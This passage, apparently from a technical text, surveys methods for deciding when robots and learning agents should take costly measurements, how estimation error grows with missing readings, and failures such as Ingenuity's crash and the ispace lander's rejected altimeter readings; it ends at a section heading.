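*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a simple learning method, AMRL-Q. It keeps a table with two entries for each action in each state, one for taking the action and measuring and one for taking it without measuring. The measuring entries start slightly higher, so the system measures often at first. From these measurements it learns how likely each next state is, and when it does not measure, it guesses its current state from these probabilities.

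The method fails because of how it updates the table. Each entry moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus a penalty if the system measured. When the system has only guessed the next state, it uses that state's value as if the guess were certain, so measuring never appears to lead to a better decision. As the starting advantage fades, the entry for measuring settles below the entry for not measuring by the size of the penalty, and the system stops measuring for good.

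Bellinger and colleagues wanted the system to shift from measuring to estimating as it learned. This is right when the result of every action is certain, because a system that has tried each action once can then work out its state without measuring. When results depend on chance, the system can learn the odds perfectly and still not know what a particular action did. In the retry task, AMRL-Q ends up with a reward of about 0.8 even if the penalty for measuring is almost zero. Krale and colleagues point out that the resulting loss has no upper limit, however small the penalty, because it depends on how much reward a wrong guess loses.

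### Acting first, then measuring

Krale and colleagues' act-then-measure rule splits each decision into two steps. The system first chooses a control action by averaging known-state values over its belief, as QMDP does. It then calculates the measuring value of that action and measures if the result is not negative. Only the second step accounts for uncertainty about future states.

This can stop QMDP from waiting forever in the two-exit example. The robot still chooses to wait, but it can now measure while it waits, at a cost of 1. Measuring now is worth 8.5 and measuring one step later is worth about 8.1, so the measuring value is about 0.4 and the robot measures.

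That calculation needs the true value of continuing on a belief, which often takes too long to work out. Krale and colleagues suggest using known-state values instead, and expect this to cause more measurements than necessary. In the two-exit example, it causes too few. With known-state values, leaving by the good exit is worth 10 and waiting once more is worth 9.5, so a measurement seems to gain only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. This is less than the measurement cost of 1, so the robot goes back to waiting for ever.

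With exact values, the rule has a guarantee. A system that follows QMDP and measures at every step loses at most the discounted sum of the prices it pays. Act-then-measure does at least as well, because it chooses its control actions in the same way and decides optimally when to measure. Its loss compared with the best policy is therefore at most

c + γc + γ²c + … = c ÷ (1 − γ).

The loss can be this large. For example, a robot may have two routes to the same office. One is very slightly better if the robot always knows its state, but following it requires a measurement at every step, while the other requires none. Act-then-measure ignores the cost of measuring when it chooses how to move, so it takes the first route and incurs that cost at every step.

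Krale and colleagues tested the rule on frozen lake, a standard toy task in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and receives a penalty of 0.05 for each measurement. With a discount factor of 0.95, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 1, the whole reward. The limit is lower for short runs, falling to 0.40 if an agent that always measures would finish in ten steps.

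They compared two variants of their method, ATMQ and Dyna-ATMQ, with AMRL-Q and an adapted version of observe-then-plan. Unlike ATMQ, Dyna-ATMQ also trains on simulated steps between real ones. The table gives the average return after learning, with the penalty for measuring already subtracted.

| Task | ATMQ | Dyna-ATMQ | AMRL-Q | Observe-then-plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry task, price 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
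| Retry task, price 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Retry task, price 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Frozen lake, moves always succeed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, semi-slippery | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Frozen lake, slippery | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

In the retry task, the best possible average returns at the three measurement costs are about 0.94, 0.88 and 0.80. At a cost of 0.10, measuring was still worthwhile, but observe-then-plan had already stopped doing it. All the methods stopped measuring at some costs where it would still have been worthwhile.

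The difference is clearest on the semi-slippery lake, where the agent always moves in the direction it chose but half the time slides two squares instead of one. The act-then-measure variants took about three measurements per run, while the older methods took none. If the measurement penalties are added back to ATMQ's return, it appears to have reached the goal in about 88% of runs.

On the fully slippery lake, the agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time, and no method did well. Knowing its position helps the agent less when it has so little control over where it moves, and twenty measurements would use up the entire reward.

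These early results come from a 4-by-4 grid with only five repetitions, and the methods store a separate value for every square. The returns of the act-then-measure variants fell quickly on larger grids, although they stayed above zero on far bigger grids than AMRL-Q could handle.

### Several steps without looking

Neural networks let similar methods work on tasks with continuous positions and speeds, where the states can't all be listed in a table. In *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021) gave standard learning programs the option to skip a measurement. A program that skipped one received the last measured state again, with a flag marking it as old.

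On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, one of these programs learned to measure at every second step. It kept the pole up for the full 200 steps with half the measurements. It learned the same pattern whether the penalty per measurement was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. It could not manage two steps in a row without measuring, because it had only one old reading to go on, so a higher penalty reduced its return without changing its behaviour.

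In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023) tried a different arrangement, called DMSOA, in which the agent chooses an action and how many times to repeat it, up to a fixed maximum, then measures after the last repetition. They compared it with an agent of the 2021 type, which decides at each step whether to measure. The table gives the share of steps with a measurement, calculated from their reported ratios.

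| Task | DMSOA | Deciding at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: balance a pole | 44% | 73% |
| Acrobot: swing a jointed arm above a line | 69% | 49% |
| Lunar Lander: land a simulated craft | 39% | 75% |

On Acrobot, the agent that decided at each step measured less but did worse. In several tasks, once it expected to succeed, it stopped measuring for the rest of the run. If its expectation was wrong, it had no way to find out, so it took much longer to swing the arm over the line, and in the video game Pong it generally lost the point. DMSOA can't make this mistake because every sequence of repeated actions ends with a measurement. A designer can build the same protection into other planners by limiting how long the robot may go without measuring, regardless of the value it calculates for the next measurement.

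### When measuring does harm

In an ACNO-MDP, the gain from a measurement before subtracting the penalty for measuring is never negative, because the robot can always ignore what it learns. This depends on measurements not changing the world. In practice, a scanner that uses a lot of power can reduce how far a robot can travel, and some chemical tests destroy the sample.

*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) models measurements that can change future states. It divides the benefit of a measurement into two parts. The immediate part comes from choosing the next action with better knowledge, and is never negative. The delayed part is the change in future rewards that measuring causes. If a scan adds 0.2 to the reward from a robot's next turn but uses battery charge that would have added 0.3 later, the robot should not scan,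 even though scanning carries no immediate penalty.

A fixed penalty can represent the delayed harm of a measurement only if that harm is about the same each time. The charge used by one scan hardly matters when a robot's battery is full, but it may leave the robot stranded when the battery is nearly empty.

Gao and colleagues tested their method on 42 simulated users of HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages people to walk. Each simulated user is modelled on data from a real participant. Each day the system can send a walking suggestion and can also send a survey asking how committed the user is to being active. Too many surveys make users lose interest, which makes the suggestions less effective.

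No single policy was best in every case. Always sending the survey worked best when surveys did no harm. Never sending it worked best when surveys did some harm and the answer rarely affected whether a suggestion would help. When surveys did a little harm but the answer could change the right decision, the method that learned when to ask did clearly better than both. Never asking became much less attractive when the researchers removed the user's recorded activity, which had provided information without a survey. A designer deciding how often a robot should use an intrusive sensor should therefore first check what its other sensors already provide.

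### Searching when both travel and sensing take time

A search robot has to choose between driving a long way to the most informative viewpoint and staying nearby to take more readings. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (Banerjee and Schneider, 2026) measures both driving and sensing in seconds, so its planner can add the two times together. In its simulations, robots with noisy sensors search a grid for hidden targets, and each reading takes either 0 or 50 seconds.

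Their planner uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a plausible sequence of actions through many small corrections. They compared it with CAST, an earlier planner that simulates possible sequences one branch at a time. When readings took no time, CAST found the target faster by making short hops and taking extra readings. When readings took 50 seconds, the new planner did better on a row of 16 squares because it needed fewer readings. On an 8-by-8 grid with one robot, CAST was faster at both reading times. The new planner relied on a learned estimate of driving distance that was not accurate enough, whereas CAST calculated the distance directly.

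Choosing an action also takes time. On the larger grid, the new planner took 133 seconds per decision and CAST took 405, though they ran on different types of processor. Both times are much longer than the 50 seconds a reading takes, so a robot that plans this slowly could take an extra reading in less time than it needs to decide whether to take it. The totals for driving and sensing don't include planning time.

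### How often trained robots need new sensor data

If measurements usually helped very little, a designer could save a lot by making robots sense less often. *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot* (Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman, 2025) tested this on seven simulated tasks: swinging up a pole, catching a ball in a cup, spinning an object with a finger, placing a nut on a peg, putting a pod in a coffee machine, threading a needle through a hole, and pushing a T-shaped block into position.

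The robots used policies that plan several actions ahead from each observation. Some had learned by trial and error with a model of the task, and others by imitating demonstrations. Krishna and colleagues left the policies unchanged and varied only how many planned actions the robot carried out before it sensed again. They compared the total reward with the total from sensing at every step.

In most tasks, sensing only once every five steps barely reduced the robot's performance. In the nut, coffee and needle tasks, performance did not fall much even when the robot sensed only once, at the start. However, this counts only the policy's sensing. Robots often pass a policy's actions to a low-level controller that continues to read the joint sensors.

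A second experiment looked for the moments when sensing mattered. The researchers reset the simulator to a chosen state, made the robot act without new observations for between 1 and 100 steps, and then let it sense normally until the end. With five runs for each length, this took 500 runs per state. They found three typical patterns:

- The loss stayed near zero however long the robot went without sensing. With the pole already upright, for example, this lasted for about 70 steps, or 0.7 seconds.
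- The loss grew steadily. When the robot pushed the T-shaped block, small errors in contact added up and took time to correct.
- The loss jumped at a particular moment. In one run of the ball-catching task, the observation at step 20 was critical, and the robot needed no others before or after it.

The jumps show that average performance can be misleading. A robot that senses every five steps may do well overall but still fail to sense at the one moment that determines whether it catches the ball.

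The study provides much less evidence about unpredictable settings than its main numbers suggest. Its seven simulators were deterministic, so the same action in the same state always had the same result, and the sensors were perfect and instantaneous. Krishna and colleagues explain that an ideal policy in such a world never needs a second measurement, because it can calculate every later state from the first. The small losses therefore show how well the trained policies could predict their simulators. No simulator contained a person who might step into the robot's path, so the losses don't measure how the policies would handle that.

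The researchers did add chance to a simpler task, in which a robot crosses an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms. The robot sometimes carried out a random action instead of the one it had chosen. Without this randomness, the best policy gained nothing from sensing after the first step. As random actions became more likely, sensing less often caused greater losses. Errors in the robot's model of the grid had a similar effect, even when the grid was deterministic.

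Rare events can quickly change the result. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that someone pushes a cart into the corridor ahead. The chance that this happens is about 5% over five steps without looking, and about 39% over fifty. A test without carts would give both intervals a perfect score.

The study supports sensing at well-chosen moments. In the four-room task, the researchers set a limit on lost reward and let the robot go without sensing as long as the measured loss stayed within that limit. This did better than sensing at fixed intervals for most sensing rates.

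That comparison also shows whether a robot's sensing choices helped, which many tests of active sensing leave unclear. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that control what their cameras see, points out that success at a task does not show that they did. A robot that picks its own viewpoints may succeed just because it gets more images. A tester can check this by giving a second robot the same number of images on a fixed schedule and comparing the results.

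### Who sets the price, and what happens if it is wrong

Nam and colleagues assume that the system knows the cost of a measurement, but someone has to set that cost, and in the experiments the researchers chose it. Bellinger and colleagues' 2020 tests used 0.05 for one task and 0.01 for three others, and the reward for reaching the goal was usually 1. These values are useful for comparing methods, but the designer of a delivery robot cannot use them to decide what a two-second stop should cost.

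A measurement is easiest to weigh against the task when both use the same resource, as in Banerjee and Schneider's searches, where both were counted in seconds. It is much harder when a measurement takes time and a missed one causes an injury. The designer then has to decide how many seconds of delay are worth a given reduction in risk, which is a judgement about people's safety as well as an engineering choice. The delay and the injury may also affect different people. Slow deliveries hurt the operator's business, but a passer-by gets injured if the robot doesn't look, so an operator who considers only its own losses will make the robot look too rarely.

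An error in the price matters only if it changes what the robot does. In the retry task, measuring is worthwhile up to a price of 0.16. If the true price is 0.05 and the designer sets 0.15, the robot still measures and loses nothing. If the designer sets 0.25, it stops measuring and earns 0.80 instead of 0.94. The opposite mistake can lose just as much. If the true price is 0.30 and the designer sets 0.10, the robot keeps measuring and earns about 0.63 instead of 0.80. Before seeking an exact figure, a designer can find the price at which the robot's behaviour would change and check whether the true price could plausibly lie on the other side of it from the estimate.

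Some reward schemes meant to limit measurements also encourage the wrong behaviour. In the 2023 study by Bellinger and colleagues, agents received a bonus for each step without a measurement. On Lunar Lander, the agent that decided at each step whether to measure earned a slightly higher total reward than DMSOA, although it landed successfully far less often. It took longer to land, which gave it more steps on which to earn the bonus.

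A designer can limit the number of measurements instead of assigning a cost to each one, and Krale and colleagues suggest this kind of constraint for future work. But the designer still has to choose the limit, and a robot that reaches it early has to finish the task without further measurements.

Even an accurate penalty for measuring does not help if the robot is overconfident. In the example with two doors, suppose the robot assigns a 99% probability to the left door when its evidence supports only 80%. It calculates that a measurement would gain 0.01 on average, when the real figure is 0.20. With a penalty of 0.05, it skips the measurement and does 0.15 worse on average than if it had measured. It also misses a reading that could have exposed the error, so it remains overconfident for the next decision.

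## Missing and outdated observations

A robot that can take a reading at any time can give up some reward to correct an overconfident belief. Many systems can't get a reading when they need one, because a radio link drops a message, a camera faces featureless sand, or a vehicle is under ice that blocks satellite signals. Until the next observation arrives, the planner has only its own predictions, and how quickly these go wrong determines how long it can safely continue.

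### How error grows without a measurement

Take a system whose state is a single number, such as a drone's sideways distance from its planned line. Each step multiplies the state by a constant a and adds a random disturbance with variance q. If the system's estimate has an error variance of P, then after one step without a measurement the variance is

a²P + q.

As in the earlier drone example, the system's own commands don't affect the variance. The table starts from P = 1 with q = 1.

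| Steps without a measurement | Variance, a = 0.8 | Variance, a = 1 | Variance, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 2 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 3 | 4.51 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 4 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.48 | 5 | 11.80 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 11 | 123 |
| 20 | 2.78 | 21 | 4,808 |

If *a* is below 1, old errors fade and the variance levels off, as in a room that drifts back towards the outside temperature. If *a* equals 1, old errors stay and new ones add to them, which is roughly what happens when a robot works out its position by counting wheel turns. If *a* is above 1, the system enlarges every error, as a falling pole does.

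These figures show how long a system can go without measuring. If the drone can tolerate a standard deviation of 3 metres, its variance can reach 9 square metres. That allows three steps without a measurement when a is 1.2, eight when a is 1, and any number when a is 0.8.

A late reading has a similar effect. If a reading with a variance of 1 arrives three steps late and a is 1.2, the system has to predict forward over those three steps, and its estimate of the current state has a variance of 7.50. The reading may still be the best information available, but if the system treats it as current, it will calculate a variance of 1 when the real one is at least 7.50.

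Ingenuity, a small NASA helicopter that flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024, had a timing fault on its sixth flight. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains that the navigation program compares each camera image with a prediction of what the camera should have seen at that moment. About 54 seconds into the flight, the helicopter lost a single image. The camera took thirty images a second, so the loss itself hardly mattered, but every later image arrived with the wrong time attached. At the planned speed of 4 metres per second, a timing error of a thirtieth of a second puts the ground 13 centimetres from where the program expects it. The program kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the helicopter tilted back and forth by more than 20 degrees before landing safely about 5 metres from its target.

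### The critical arrival probability

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, asked how many lost measurements a system can tolerate. They had in mind a vehicle that navigates using sensors spread over a wide area, which send their readings over unreliable wireless links. In their model, a measurement arrives at each step with probability λ, independently of earlier steps. When none arrives, the Kalman filter uses its prediction without correcting it.

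They proved that there is a sharp threshold. For an unstable system with one number as its state, meaning one with a above 1 (or below −1), the expected error variance stays bounded only if

λ > 1 − 1/a².

With a = 1.2, the threshold is about 0.31. For a state made of several numbers, applying the same formula to the part whose errors grow fastest gives a minimum, and some systems need more measurements than that.

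The chance of missing n measurements in a row is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows, while the error variance at the end of such a gap grows roughly as a²ⁿ. Their product grows with n if (1 − λ)a² is more than 1 and shrinks if it is less, so setting (1 − λ)a² equal to 1 gives the formula for the threshold. The table shows these quantities for a = 1.2, with each gap starting from a variance of 1.

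| Measurements missed in a row | Variance at the end | Chance if λ = 0.25 | Chance × variance | Chance if λ = 0.40 | Chance × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 1 in 4 | 4.3 | 1 in 13 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 123 | 1 in 18 | 6.9 | 1 in 165 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 4,808 | 1 in 315 | 15 | 1 in 27,000 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 7.1 million | 1 in 99,000 | 71 | 1 in 750 million | 0.009 |

When the arrival probability λ is 0.25, longer gaps are rarer but add more to the average error, so the average grows without limit. At λ = 0.40, long gaps add almost nothing. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a = −1.25, for which the threshold is λ = 0.36, and found that the estimation error grew far larger at λ = 0.3 than at λ = 0.4.

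A system can track well most of the time even when its average error variance is unbounded. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, a later paper with the same main title, Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009) proved that for a broad class of systems the error variance settles into a stable distribution at any arrival probability above zero. Below the threshold, that distribution has no finite mean. In the example with λ = 0.25, the last measurement is at most two steps old 58% of the time, so the variance is usually below 5 and the system would probably appear to work well in a short test.

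The threshold also depends on which average the designer chooses. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the expected error and the expected squared error have different critical probabilities. The error grows by a factor of a per step and its square by a², so the same reasoning gives a threshold of 1 − 1/a for the expected error, or about 0.17 when a = 1.2. At an arrival probability of 0.25, this system therefore has a finite average error but an infinite average squared error, and a designer can't determine from either average whether the drone will hit a wall.

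This theory optimistically assumes that any measurement that arrives reduces the variance to about that of the sensor's own error, however far the estimate has drifted. In practice, a drone that has strayed far enough may no longer see the landmarks it needs, so a long gap between measurements makes the next one less likely to arrive.

### What an average arrival rate hides

Suppose three sensors each deliver half of their readings on average, well above the critical probability of 0.31. Again, a = 1.2 and the variance is 1 after each reading. The first sensor delivers at every second step, so the variance never exceeds 2.44. The second has a 50% chance of delivering at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 1,000 steps, it has about a 38% chance of at least one gap of ten steps or more, which would raise the variance to at least 123. The third works for twenty steps and then fails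 for twenty, so the variance reaches 4,808 in every gap.

Even when most readings arrive, some gaps can be too long for the drone to tolerate. If it can tolerate only three blind steps in a row and each reading arrives independently with probability 0.9, the chance that four given readings all fail to arrive is 1 in 10,000. But at ten steps a second, the drone takes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes, and the chance of missing at least four readings in a row during that time is about 59%.

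That figure still holds only if each loss is independent of the one before, as Sinopoli and colleagues assume. Losses in the field often share a lasting cause, such as a hill between a robot and its radio mast. A designer therefore needs to know the longest gap between observations that the place and the sensor can produce, and whether the system can survive it, neither of which can be determined from the average loss rate.

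### Committing to actions until the next observation

In many tasks, what the system does affects when the next observation arrives. Ryabchenko and Mou, in whose model action a reveals the state with probability β(a), prove that the best policy needs only two pieces of information, the last state the system observed and the list of actions it has taken since. From these it can calculate its belief. The value of an action is then

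expected reward now + γ × [β(a) × value of continuing with the state known + (1 − β(a)) × value of continuing with a longer list],

where γ is the discount factor.

They also show that the system loses nothing by committing to a whole sequence of actions as soon as it observes the state, because a policy that decides afresh at every step would follow a fixed sequence until the next observation anyway. The sequence can include a response to a long gap between observations. For example, a delivery robot might plan to drive for five steps, slow down for three and then stop. It slows down only if the first five steps bring no observation.

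The model assumes that the chance of an observation depends only on the action, so a missing observation gives no information about where the system is. This assumption often fails. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in the right corridor, where its camera reads a door number on half of its attempts, or in a wrong corridor with no door numbers. After four failed attempts, the probability that it is in the wrong corridor rises from 50% to 94%. A robot that treated the failures as uninformative would leave the probability at 50%. The robot could still fix its sequence of actions in advance, but it would have to count each missing observation as evidence when calculating the sequence.

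Ryabchenko and Mou's proof about how fast a system can learn assumes that the system can find the best of infinitely many sequences. In their experiments, they restricted the choice to 1,012 sequences that end in a repeating pattern.

In the experiments, the harm from rare observations depended heavily on the task. An agent moved along a chain of six positions with a current, and at each step it saw its position with a probability between 0.05 and 0.5. In one task, the large reward was at the upstream end, so the best plan was always to push against the current. The agent learned this plan at every observation rate, and faster with fewer observations, because committing to actions for longer carried it further upstream. In the other task, the reward was in the middle and the current pulled the agent away from it, so the agent had to correct its position repeatedly and earned more when it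 observed more often.

Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a single bad step can lose only a little reward. If one long gap in observations can destroy the vehicle, the designer has to represent that loss as a state the vehicle can't leave.

A system can also keep its expected error variance bounded by choosing its actions. Suppose that a drone has a 10% chance of getting a reading at each step when it flies fast and a 50% chance when it flies slowly, and that a is 1.2 in both cases. If it always flies fast, (1 − λ)a² is 0.9 × 1.44 = 1.30, and its expected error variance grows without limit. If it alternates between fast and slow steps, the chance of missing two readings in a row is 0.45, and the variance grows by a factor of 2.07 over those two steps. The product is 0.93, which is below 1, so the expected variance stays bounded. This holds even though the mean arrival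 probability of 0.30 is slightly below the critical value for independent losses at a constant rate, because the regular slow steps shorten the longest gaps between readings.

### Ingenuity's last flights

Ingenuity estimated its motion by adding up the accelerations and rotations its motion sensors measured. Errors build up quickly in such a sum, so the helicopter corrected it by tracking ground features with a downward-facing camera. NASA JPL, which built the helicopter, reports in *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) that engineers designed this system for flat, pebbly ground and up to five flights. By January 2024 the helicopter had flown 71 times and reached a region of steep sand ripples with few features to track.

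There were warning signs. SpaceNews reported from a team briefing in December 2024 that the navigation system was starting to have difficulty on Flight 70, though still within the range of earlier experience. Flight 71 ended in an emergency landing at a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design limit. The helicopter appeared undamaged. Controllers then planned Flight 72 as a short vertical hop, partly to find out where the helicopter was.

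Data from that flight, on 18 January 2024, show the helicopter climbing to 12 metres, hovering and starting to descend after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough features. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

If the helicopter estimates its speed by adding up accelerations for twelve seconds, a constant error of 0.04 metres per second squared makes the estimate wrong by about 0.5 metres per second, which was roughly the sideways speed limit at landing. Misjudging the helicopter's tilt by about two-thirds of a degree would be enough to cause this error, because a small part of Mars's gravity would then look like sideways acceleration. These figures only illustrate the scale, as some features may have remained in view.

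The lifetime average would not have revealed the danger. Ingenuity flew for more than two hours in total, so even if every image in those twelve seconds was useless, the useless images covered less than 0.2% of its flying time. They came one after another because they all showed the same sand.

The team can document the loss of features, the marks in the sand where the helicopter bounced and ploughed through it, and photographs of four blades broken about a third of the way from the tip. The marks indicate a high sideways speed. According to NASA JPL, the helicopter probably hit the slope of a ripple, tipped over sharply, and overloaded its spinning blades. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot on the early flights, acknowledged that several scenarios fit the data. The team had earlier suspected that the blades struck the ground, but has since dropped that idea. According to SpaceNews, fatigue or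 unseen damage from Flight 71 might also have broken the blades just before touchdown. That possibility concerns how the blades broke, not the navigation failure, which flight data directly support.

The helicopter had no extra reading available during those twelve seconds. Its camera normally took thirty pictures a second, and more pictures of blank sand would have added little. Controllers could, however, have left it on the ground beforehand. They wanted the information the hop would bring, but getting it required flying over and landing on the kind of ground where the helicopter's navigation had just failed. A grounded helicopter could not have scouted anything, and Ingenuity had already far outlasted its planned five flights, so the decision is easier to fault in hindsight than it was at the time.

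NASA JPL's *NASA Tests Drones in Death Valley, Preps for Martian Sands and Skies* (2025) describes how engineers flew three drones over bare desert dunes that year to develop navigation software for such terrain. Among other things, they learned how different camera filters help a drone track the ground, which could improve sensing on a future aircraft.

### Ran under the ice

Ran was a seven-metre underwater vehicle that the University of Gothenburg used to map the undersides of Antarctic ice shelves, the floating extensions of glaciers. It disappeared in early 2024. In open water, an underwater vehicle can surface and get a satellite fix when its position estimate is uncertain. Ran was working under 200 to 500 metres of ice, so it could get a fix only before it dived and after it came back out.

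*Swirls and scoops*, a study by Ran's operators of its 2022 missions under the Dotson Ice Shelf, explains how the vehicle navigated. Sonar measured its speed relative to the seabed below or the ice above, and a navigation computer added up the movements to estimate its position. Ran had to stay within 100 metres of one of these surfaces to navigate accurately, so the operators sent it straight down to the seabed, along the bottom into the cavity, and only then up to the ice.

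Even so, the upward sonar sometimes could not track the ice, for example when Ran passed under a fracture. The position data then had errors of up to 300 metres. Currents under the shelf were roughly 0.2 metres per second, and a vehicle drifting at that speed without correcting for it would be 300 metres off after 25 minutes. Ran's computer also estimated the current, which should have made the error grow more slowly. The operators later reduced the errors by reprocessing the data from the whole mission, including the satellite fix taken after the ascent. The positions in the finished maps are therefore more accurate than those Ran calculated during the dive.

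Such errors build up even when missions go well. *Crevasse refreezing and signatures of retreat observed at Kamb Ice Stream* reports errors typically below 50 metres for a smaller vehicle on missions that went up to 1 kilometre from the starting hole. The errors arose mostly because the sonar lost its lock. Ran went much farther in 2022, up to 17 kilometres into the Dotson cavity.

This kind of growth is close to the case a = 1, for which the critical probability is zero. In that model, any regular supply of satellite fixes, however sparse, would keep the expected error bounded, but no fixes were available under the ice.

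Much less is known about how Ran was lost than about Ingenuity's crash. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* reports that Ran followed a preprogrammed route, without continuous contact with the ship, and failed to appear at the meeting point. Searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme Ran was part of, thinks the vehicle is very likely still deep under the Dotson shelf, where its last mission was to take place.

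Everything beyond that is conjecture. Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, said, "All we know is that something unexpected happened under the ice." Her team suspects that the vehicle got into trouble and that something then stopped it from getting out. A navigation error would fit, but so would a collision or a mechanical fault. Ran therefore isn't a proven case of a vehicle lost through missing observations. But its loss shows that working without contact can also leave operators with no data from which to learn the cause.

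Ran's earlier successes were weak evidence that this dive would be safe. According to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*, Ran had completed more than 40 missions under ice, some lasting over 24 hours without communication. If each mission had carried a 2% risk of loss, Ran would still have had about a 45% chance of completing 40 in a row.

Ran could have spent less time without sonar tracking by taking a shorter route or staying near the seabed, but it would have produced fewer maps of the ice. It could not surface for a fix. Some vehicles can cope with this without knowing where they are. The glider in *Ross Ice Shelf frontal zone subjected to increasing melting* can't determine its position when it comes up under ice, so it dives again in a preset direction and repeats this until it reaches open water. That glider started about 100 metres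 from the edge of its ice shelf, and a fixed heading is a much weaker safeguard many kilometres inside a cavity with an uneven roof.

The University of Gothenburg has ordered a replacement, Ran II, for delivery in the winter of 2026–27. The university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* lists improved navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies among the upgrades. Better navigation should make position error grow more slowly during a dive, but nobody can tell whether it would have saved the original.

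## False and degraded readings taken as true

A reading can be false even when no measurement is missing, and the system has to decide whether to use it. Often it can check the reading only against its own prediction, which may also be wrong.

### Testing a reading against a prediction

Suppose a drone predicts that it is 50 metres above the ground, with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and its altimeter's error has a standard deviation of 4 metres. If both figures are right, the gap between reading and prediction has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. A reading of 62 metres would be 2.4 standard deviations from the prediction, which is unusual but not alarming. A reading of 90 metres would be eight standard deviations away, and a fault would explain it far better than chance.

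An estimator can run this test on every reading before using it. For a reading z, a predicted reading m, a prediction variance P and a sensor variance R, it calculates

d = |z − m| ÷ √(P + R)

and discards the reading if d is above a threshold k. It then continues on its prediction alone, as if the reading had never arrived. Engineers call the accepted range a gate.

The table shows how different thresholds affect the drone. It assumes Gaussian errors, ten readings a second, and a fault that adds 15 metres to the altimeter's readings on top of their usual noise.

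| Threshold k | Largest gap accepted | Good readings rejected | Average time between false rejections | Faulty readings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 m | 4.6% | 2 seconds | 16% |
| 3 | 15 m | 0.27% | 37 seconds | 50% |
| 4 | 20 m | 0.006% | 26 minutes | 84% |
| 5 | 25 m | 0.00006% | 2 days | 98% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, but better information can reduce both. If the prediction and the altimeter were each twice as accurate, the same fault would be six standard deviations out instead of three. A threshold of 3 would then accept about one in 700 of the faulty readings and still reject only 0.27% of good ones.

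A low threshold causes more false rejections. Scattered ones do little harm, because a drone that takes ten readings a second can easily do without one. But when the prediction is wrong, false rejections come in long runs. If P, the estimated uncertainty of the prediction, is too small, correct readings fall outside the gate. Rejecting them leaves the prediction uncorrected, so the next correct reading falls outside as well.

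In principle the gate reopens by itself, because P grows while the estimator uses no readings. How soon depends on how quickly the designers expected the prediction error to grow. Suppose correct readings differ from the prediction by 3,000 metres and k is 3. The gate accepts them only once the combined standard deviation reaches 1,000 metres, a variance of 1,000,000 square metres. If the estimator adds 100 square metres of variance per second, this takes nearly three hours.

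### A correct altimeter that the lander ignored

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 after the lander's software rejected correct readings (ispace, 2023). The lander began its descent at an altitude of about 100 kilometres. When it crossed the rim of a crater on the way to its landing site, the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude rose by the same amount. Mehta identifies the crater as Atlas in *Moon Monday #129* and notes that the laser rangefinder had measured the change correctly.

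The altimeter's new reading differed from the software's own altitude estimate by more than the designers had allowed for, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on. The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre per second, upright, with an estimated altitude of zero and a real altitude of about 5 kilometres. At 1 metre per second, the rest of the descent would have taken about 83 minutes. The lander kept sinking slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

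The crater's depth explains only about 3 of those 5 kilometres. Errors that grew while the lander ignored its altimeter could account for the rest, but ispace's announcement doesn't break the figure down.

ispace had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter broke. A false high reading is dangerous, because a lander that wrongly counts on 3 extra kilometres will brake too late. But the software treated every large jump in the reading as an altimeter fault. Suppose the chance of a fault during the crossing was 1 in 1,000, the chance of a steep drop in the ground was 1 in 100, and either would produce the same jump. Given such a jump, the probability that the ground had dropped is 91%. If the model contains no steep terrain, a drop has zero probability from the start, like the photograph of a door in the earlier example, and all the probability goes to a fault, however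 reliable the altimeter is.

ispace could have predicted the drop with near certainty from maps of the route. But it moved the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and later determined that its landing simulations had not adequately included the terrain on the way to the new site.

The later readings could also have helped show whether the change was real. After a momentary glitch, an altimeter's readings return to their old level, and a stuck altimeter repeats the same number. Over a real drop in the terrain, the readings settle at a new level and then decrease at the speed of the descent. A filter that judges each reading separately against the old prediction can't use this pattern. A designer could have the software store the readings it rejects and check whether they agree with one another.

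### A saturated sensor that the lander believed

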